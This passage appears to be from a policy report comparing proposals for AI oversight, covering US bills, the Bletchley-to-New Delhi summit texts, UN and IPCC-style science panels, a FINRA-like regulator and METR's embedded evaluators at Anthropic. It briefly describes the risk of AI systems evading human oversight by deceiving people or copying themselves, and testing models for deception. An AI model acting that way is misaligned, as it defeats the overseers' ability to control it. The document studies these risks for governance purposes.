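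Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect, a worry shared across party lines. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration giving one party early access to a model before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. It cites China, where the government can already veto AI products. China requires companies to register public chatbots and have them assessed before launch. This is the clearest case of binding approval so far, but the assessments deal heavily with political content.

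Published standards would also help testers resist political pressure. In October 2020 the White House was holding up FDA guidance that would have made it almost impossible to clear a Covid vaccine before the presidential election. FDA staff put the criteria into papers for a public advisory meeting, and the White House then gave way. CAISSI's staff have no such document to cite. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department.

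### Three proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress have wanted a formal approval system for years. In September 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing at which Altman testified, introduced a bill that would require a federal safety evaluation before developers could sell an advanced model across state lines. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) called the bill an approval framework. Congress did not pass it.

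*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals made by December 2026, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A government order |
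| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The lack of an approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

Schiff's bill is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would have to wait for permission to release a model. If the regulator has only a power to block, a model is released unless officials act in time, and an understaffed regulator may not. The FDA worked roughly this way between 1938 and 1962, and it took Kelsey's stubbornness to keep thalidomide off the market. A proposal that circulated in June 2026 was weaker still. According to comments in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would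 make government testing compulsory but give the testers no power to block a model, and developers could proceed if the testers missed a deadline. The institute warned that such a requirement would be effective only if the testers had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

On testing, however, MONITOR and FRONTIER look more like Europe's rules for medical devices than like drug approval. European device makers pay private bodies to certify their products. One of these bodies approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The fraud lasted until French officials inspected the factory in 2010. Independent testers of AI models could face the same pressure to keep a customer happy if developers choose and pay them. Government evaluators avoid that problem, but the government would have to compete with AI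 companies to hire them.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the FDA's control over early trials, since evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which goes beyond anything in drug law. The FDA can stop a trial, but it does not limit the pace of drug discovery. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but they see its timetable as its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

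All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, a minimum demand of the campaign groups behind September's letter to the Senate, which ARI published. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Any of these bills would also replace his officials' private discretion with rules that a court could enforce. The White House has so far preferred agreements with companies, including an accord with AI chief executives that Trump calls "morally binding". The task force responsible for the accord discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

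## Which precedents appear in the declarations from Bletchley to Paris?

Several political leaders repeated the advocates' comparisons in public, but very few of the comparisons appeared in the texts governments agreed on. Across four summits, governments named only one group of older safety rules, the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and only in one document.

The table covers the main texts. Its fourth column lists mechanisms that resemble parts of older regimes. The signatories did not say where these ideas came from, so any borrowing is an inference. The other columns come from the documents and their lists of signatories.

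| Document | Who agreed to it | Older safety rules named | Similar mechanisms, no source named | Words for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | None | Safety testing, categories of risk, a research network | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Monitoring of safety incidents, a network of safety institutes | "broad range of risks" |
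| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons conventions, Resolution 1540 | Risk thresholds, outside evaluations | "severe risks" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | None | Risk thresholds, a promise to halt | "severe" and "intolerable" risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 countries and various organisations, without the US and UK | None | Observatories for energy and jobs, a scientific panel | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
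| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | None | Shared tools and benchmarks | None |

The language about danger also became milder. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration.

### What leaders said at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak set out his plans for the summit in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), six days before it opened. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war, but told people not to lose sleep over it and added, "I don't want to be alarmist." Sunak used nuclear war to show how seriously some experts took the danger, and did not suggest an inspectorate. The only institution he proposed to imitate was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate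 science for governments. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet fully understood.

US Vice President Kamala Harris warned that AI-designed biological weapons could endanger millions of lives in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. She promised that the United States would work with its allies to "apply existing international rules and norms to AI" and to create new ones, which is close to a definition of norm grafting. But her main example was military, although the summits dealt only with civilian AI. She wanted armies that use AI to obey humanitarian law, and announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on this.

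Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the most ambitious comparisons on 2 November in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023). She drew one lesson from the history of the atomic bomb, that scientists must be independent and free to warn about risks, but did not mention safeguards or the International Atomic Energy Agency. She also cited aviation's practice of reporting and investigating every error and cybersecurity's rapid sharing of alerts, and wanted both for AI within five years.

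Von der Leyen said that the aviation industry makes every incident public and always follows up recommendations, but pilots' reports are confidential and American investigators' recommendations are not binding. Still, she described a mechanism in some detail, which most leaders at Bletchley did not.

Her speech came too late to affect the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed and published the day before, according to Sunak's closing statement that day (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). European officials may have argued for the same ideas during the negotiations, but nothing in the final wording suggests that they succeeded.

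### What governments agreed there

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not use the words "nuclear", "pandemic", "extinction", "existential" or "weapon", although Sunak and Harris had both talked about biological weapons. It does use "catastrophic", which no later summit declaration repeated.

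The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The same could be said of drug companies, aircraft makers and almost any other manufacturer. The declaration does not say who would check the test results or what would happen if they were bad. The next day, ten countries and the EU made a somewhat firmer arrangement on testing, which Sunak described as an agreement among "like-minded governments" and AI companies.

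The signatories left themselves a lot of discretion by promising to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks and noting twice that policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They referred five times to working in existing international forums, but did not name any. Governments could therefore sign the text whether they wanted a new AI agency or thought the existing bodies were enough.

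### The exception at Seoul

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government texts from Seoul. In the Ministerial Statement, the signatories recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery". They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

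This is the clearest link between any summit text and an older regime, because the ministers both named Resolution 1540 and used its language. The resolution is about non-state actors and, like the ministers' text, refers to weapons "and their means of delivery". Someone thinking only about chatbots would have had little reason to mention delivery systems, such as missiles or crop sprayers. The resolution also covers nuclear weapons, but the ministers left those out of their description of the risk.

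But the ministers cited the conventions as law that already applies, not as a model for AI rules. They did not suggest inspectors like those who visit chemical plants, or a schedule sorting models by danger. They also limited the citation to "each state's obligations", wording that Israel, for one, would have needed, because it signed the statement but has never ratified the chemical weapons treaty or joined the biological one.

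The next paragraph of the same statement deals with AI systems that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers called this a severe risk too, but they cited no treaty, because none covers it. They said more data was needed and promised to work with developers on safeguards. The two paragraphs suggest that ministers cited an older rule only when it plainly covered the danger, and did not look for comparisons otherwise.

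Leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed two other texts the day before. The Statement of Intent lists "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps their safety institutes might take together. The EU signed the statement, so von der Leyen's aviation comparison may have influenced this item, but there is no direct evidence of this, and software companies and hospitals also monitor incidents. The Seoul Declaration mentions a need for "safeguards", in the general sense of protections rather than nuclear accounting.

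### China's missing signature

China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* says that China attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, but does not explain why it is not listed as a signatory. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley. China was therefore not in the group that agreed the leaders' two texts.

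The references to weapons treaties are unlikely to have put China off, since it belongs to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540. The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models and planned to cooperate through AI safety institutes, and China did not yet have an equivalent institute. Either point could have been the obstacle, or Beijing may have disliked joining a process to which it was only partly invited, but these are guesses. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list, although the EU signed in its own right.

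The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the 16 developers that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul on 21 May, the day before China's government declined to sign the ministers' statement.

### What the companies promised

The full text of the commitments is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of AGORA, a Georgetown University collection of AI laws and policies. The other signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

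Under its framework, a company first had to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It had to set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" unless protections reduced it, and explain how it had chosen them. It then had to describe those protections and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no protections could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

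That last promise resembles a drug regulator refusing approval or an aviation authority grounding an aircraft, but the company would both set the threshold and judge whether a model had crossed it. The text encourages companies to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments. It lets them withhold details from the public if publishing would increase the danger or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

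Companies were also supposed to align their thresholds with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". These presumably include the weapons conventions, which the companies did not name. The basic design, which ties protections to dangerous capabilities, closely resembles the policy that Anthropic had published eight months earlier and modelled on biosafety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published policies of this kind by then. Biosafety therefore probably influenced the commitments indirectly, though this is not apparent from the Seoul text alone.

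Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that voluntary pledges would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Commenting on the plan to set thresholds, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, stressed that international agreement was vital.

### How many companies kept the promise?

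Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments three days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. This brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, published its assessment nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they had promised. Some of those signatories had published a document, but it fell short on particular points.

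METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a later and simpler count, in which 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. Six companies had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the leading AI company in France, which hosted the summit set as the deadline.

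Of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul, ten eventually published a framework. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which built most of the leading American models, so the result is better than it looks from the number alone. But METR only counts the frameworks and does not endorse their contents.

### The thresholds that governments did not produce

Governments had set themselves a similar task in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and campaigners to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate protections, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They hoped to develop proposals for consideration before the summit in France.

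The UK government's press release was firmer than this text. In it, the government announced that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would decide together where risks became severe. The ministers had promised to collaborate and stated an ambition, but had not promised to adopt anything or named a body to do the drafting.

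The planned thresholds were not agreed in Paris. A week before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed a draft of the French statement and noted that thresholds were "entirely absent" from it. The final version omits them too. Neither version explains what happened to the plan or sets a new date.

Governments had possible thresholds to draw on but no shared wish to choose among them. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment had published a sketch of capabilities that could serve as tripwires, and several companies had written thresholds of their own. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how participants hastily moved presentations on company safety frameworks to hotels around the city, and how discussion of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley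 took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the community that felt let down in Paris, but his account of where the meetings took place is consistent with the text that came out of them.

### What the Paris statement contains

The Paris text, which Digital Watch published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), names many earlier agreements, nearly all on AI or digital policy, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the African Union's AI strategy. The energy agency it mentions is the International Energy Agency in Paris, which studies energy supply and use, not the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which carries out nuclear inspections.

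The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not say what would follow. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity, meaning false or misleading content. They also listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities, out of concern that a few companies might control the technology. That concern does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul texts.

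Fifty-seven countries signed, according to the list Digital Watch published, which has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave the number as 60. The list also includes international organisations, research institutes, a consumer group and the AI company Hugging Face. China signed, as did India, which had co-chaired the summit. Six countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing: the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The last four do not seem to have explained why publicly, and a missing name may reflect a late decision or an absent minister as easily as a refusal.

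### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

American officials gave no detailed public objection to the wording, though Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* relayed reports that the United States had raised concerns about phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations.

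If that report is right, the French gave way on at most one of the three. The final statement mentions the United Nations several times and devotes a paragraph to energy. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. The two versions are almost identical apart from the list of countries that founded a new AI initiative. American pressure could have removed the subject during those ten days, but it seems more likely that the French organisers never wanted it, since their summit envoy had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

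Explaining why Britain had not signed, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States and pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

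Britain's complaint about national security accurately described the statement, which contains nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, both central subjects at Bletchley. But the government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on national security. By then the United States had also changed its position. These later decisions do not prove that Britain was following the United States in 2025, but they make it harder to accept the official explanation as complete.

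### Britain's change of emphasis

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. Rachovitsa found that "societal impacts" also became "societal resilience" in the institute's public materials, and that phrases such as "unequal outcomes" disappeared. Britain and the United States also proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members rejected it. The United States then stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, which Britain helped to lead.

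The change narrowed the subject at least as much as it turned away from safety. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a stronger statement than anything in the Paris text. Chemical, biological and cyber dangers fit easily under security, but Britain gave up more of the agenda that Harris had defended in London, when she asked whether it was not existential for a pensioner to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm.

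A government that thinks of frontier AI as a security problem has more reason to cite weapons treaties as precedents, and less reason to cite consumer protection or medicines law. But Britain had refused to sign the one summit text of 2025 and offered no alternative wording in public, so its new emphasis on security did not put any precedent into an agreed document.

### New Delhi

The summit in India continued the trend. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its signatories addressed danger in one section, where they agreed that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". It mentions no comparison of AI to pathogens or reactors.

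Reports give different numbers of endorsers because governments kept joining. India announced 88 on 21 February 2026, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must date from between the two reports. India's foreign ministry lists 90 countries, which suggests that at least one more joined later.

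The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farmers. The countries included the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Few political texts of 2026 could have carried all those names, and this one did partly because they had to commit to so little.

It also left out "inclusive", "sustainable" and "United Nations", language that the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris. Officials had settled this beforehand. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated five days before the declaration's start date, contains nearly the same text with blanks for the signatories. A natural inference is that Indian diplomats removed the words to win American support.

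Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that companies also agreed to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. These promises are useful, but they don't continue the work on thresholds. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

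### Why the comparisons disappeared

Governments negotiate these texts in private, so any account of what they left out is partly guesswork. A leader giving a speech can choose a comparison alone, but every signatory of a declaration has to accept every word. Citing an older regime also brings up the disputes over it. India and Israel attended both Bletchley and Seoul, and neither has ever joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a drafter had proposed nuclear safeguards as the model for AI, both would have had an obvious reason to object, as would any developing country that resents the privileges of the nuclear powers.

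The need to include China probably influenced the Bletchley declaration. Sunak had defended the invitation against critics at home, and he presented China's signature as one of the summit's main achievements. That gave British negotiators a strong reason to avoid anything China might refuse. The first summit text to name older safety rules was one that China did not sign, which also suggests that its involvement affected the wording.

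The influence of developing countries is a weaker explanation. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which refers to weapons treaties. Developing countries had more influence on what was added to the texts. From Bletchley onwards, every declaration mentions access to AI or help for poorer countries.

Governments may use the same words to mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China to find which words appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The strongest link was with "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Part of the difference must come from the documents, since a European law and an American executive order serve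 different purposes, and from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. But the result helps to explain why 28 countries could all endorse "safety testing". To agree on something like type certification, they would have had to decide what they were testing for.

The need for consensus cannot fully explain why governments were reluctant to cite precedents, because smaller groups were just as reluctant. The ten countries that agreed the leaders' texts in Seoul were close partners, and they named no older safety rules. The governments behind Finland's call of September 2026 also did not name the International Atomic Energy Agency. Comparisons can help persuade an audience that a problem is serious or soluble. But governments drafting a declaration need to say what they will do, and a reference to aviation or nuclear power adds little unless they intend to copy a particular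 rule.

The conventions cited at Seoul already bound nearly every government there, so ministers could reaffirm them without conceding anything. Their lawyers could also reuse wording that other diplomats had negotiated years before. The Chicago Convention binds nearly every government too, but it does not cover AI models, so citing it would have meant proposing new duties by analogy.

The hosts had their own reasons to leave regulators out of the text. In the *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said he wanted Britain to remain one of the world's technology capitals, and he thought a reputation for safety would attract companies. A declaration that mentioned drug approvals or aircraft certificates might have deterred them. France and India also wanted investment. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion in private AI investment in France, and India's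 electronics minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years.

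## Did climate science panels and financial supervisors offer better models?

Before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak proposed to imitate only one existing institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The summit's declaration did not mention the IPCC, but the UK commissioned a scientific report like the IPCC's, and every country at the summit welcomed the plan. In 2026, American officials and AI executives took up another precedent, the supervision of brokers and banks.

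### How the climate panel works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Every five to eight years, volunteer scientists review published climate research for the IPCC and report how confident they are in each finding. The IPCC does no research of its own. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with 78,007 review comments.

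Each volume has a short summary for ministers, which the panel's 195 member governments approve line by line. Any government can object to a word, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence that blamed people for some of the warming. Delegates argued for hours over the adjective before they settled on a "discernible" human influence. In 2014 governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared that negotiators would use the graphs against them. The graphs stayed in the longer report.

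This procedure is slow and can make the wording overly cautious, but a government cannot easily dispute a finding it has already approved. The IPCC cannot order any country to act, and its rule is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate the climate convention of 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since then.

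### From Bletchley's report to the UN's panel

In December 2018, years before the Bletchley summit, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted it in the G7, and a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI, began work in 2020 instead. It never produced a general assessment of the science.

The report commissioned at Bletchley partly followed the IPCC. It reviewed existing evidence and recommended no particular policy, but it left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with a group of academics to help write it and an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The representatives could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. This meant that no government could delete a sentence,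 but also that governments weren't committed to the wording.

Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. Full editions of what is now the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. Keeping up with AI is hard even with an annual report. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front.

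The United Nations General Assembly established a permanent scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The expert panel that held back from recommending an AI agency in 2024 had recommended such a body. Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, describes its 40 members as coming from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. They serve three-year terms and must report every year.

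The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is nearly the IPCC's phrase. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the IPCC does for its working groups. These similarities are much more likely to be borrowed than coincidental. The co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

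| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of all non-military AI |
| What governments do | Nominate authors and approve summaries line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and receive the report |
| Power to regulate | None | None | None |
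| Published by late 2026 | Six full assessments since 1990 | An interim report and two full ones | A preliminary report |

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects to complete its first comprehensive one in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to a United Nations press release (2026). This range suits the many governments that worry most about being left behind, but it leaves less room for frontier models than Bengio's other report does. In the same press release, Bengio warned that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

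Even this panel, which has no power to carry out inspections or impose penalties, met opposition. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour.

### What the panels cannot see

The UN panel pointed out that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The IPCC has faced this problem for decades. An AI panel also has the problem that companies hold much of the best evidence, which the IPCC largely avoids because anyone with a satellite or a weather station can measure the climate. Outsiders need the company's agreement to test an unreleased AI model or find out what happened during training.

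A panel that reviews published work will therefore learn about frontier AI late, and partly from documents that companies chose to publish. A larger panel or more thorough reviews would not help much. Overseers need either people inside the companies or the power to demand their records, and financial supervisors have long had both at the firms they oversee.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

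Most American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body. Congress allowed such organisations in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and must approve its rules. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA and fund it, and a firm that wants to deal with the public generally has to join. FINRA examines its members' books, fines members and can expel them. It can also bar people who refuse to hand over documents. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

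The arrangement gives the government experienced examiners at no cost to taxpayers, but they can miss a great deal. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm regularly for about two decades without discovering his fraud, one of the largest in history. FINRA said afterwards that it had no authority over the part of the business where the fraud took place, but the SEC, which did, also missed it.

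The law also limits how much power the government can give a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would probably need to be overseen by a government agency that could check its reasoning, and the SEC's staff are not experts on AI.

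### The American plan of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would not be allowed to deploy a model in the United States without going through it.

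Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which an independent regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would use and what the SEC would do.

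The plan appealed to companies partly because in June officials had forced Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to restrict a release. Both companies had called the government's actions excessive. A standing body with known procedures would be more predictable, and the industry would help to set its standards. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's version, as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, was critical, and said the push for government approval of models was one of the things that had helped a Chinese competitor catch up.

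*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy researchers for the Council on Foreign Relations, said the idea could be a reasonable answer but raised concerns about industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. FINRA tries to prevent a similar conflict of interest by requiring members of the public to outnumber industry representatives on its board. The paper proposed going further by keeping industry money away from anyone who defines what "safe" means, while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment.

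FINRA's large membership also protects it in a way that an AI body could not easily copy. It has thousands of members, so it can offend almost any one of them without much risk. A frontier AI body might depend on five or six companies for both its budget and most of the people who know how to test a model.

Secrecy would also be a new problem. The Council on Foreign Relations paper points out that FINRA's examiners have never had to handle findings that a country's security might depend on. A body that held unreleased models from every leading company would attract foreign spies, and its most important findings might have to stay classified.

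The White House chose a looser approach. On 29 September, Trump and AI executives announced an entirely voluntary accord that included independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

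### Examiners with desks inside the company

The largest American banks have government examiners working in their offices all year. A bank's risks change daily and its failure can hurt people who never dealt with it, so an annual visit would not be enough. Both points apply to a frontier AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. They would also learn little about how well the company monitors its own systems. Apollo, which tests AI models, hopes to do this work itself, but the events of July support its argument.

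Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay and cited banking supervisors as a precedent. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners.

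According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand and decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

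| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | The company invited them |
| What they can see | Any record they ask for | Roughly what the company's risk staff see |
| What they can order | Their agency can fine the bank, stop a practice or remove managers | Nothing |
| What the public learns | Very little, since most findings are confidential | METR's conclusions, with redactions |

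Anthropic adopted the bank examiner's on-site presence but not the examiner's authority. Its version is better in one respect, because bank examiners report privately to their agency, and the public may not learn of a problem until after the bank has failed.

### The first reports

METR's first assessment under high access showed how much the redactions matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

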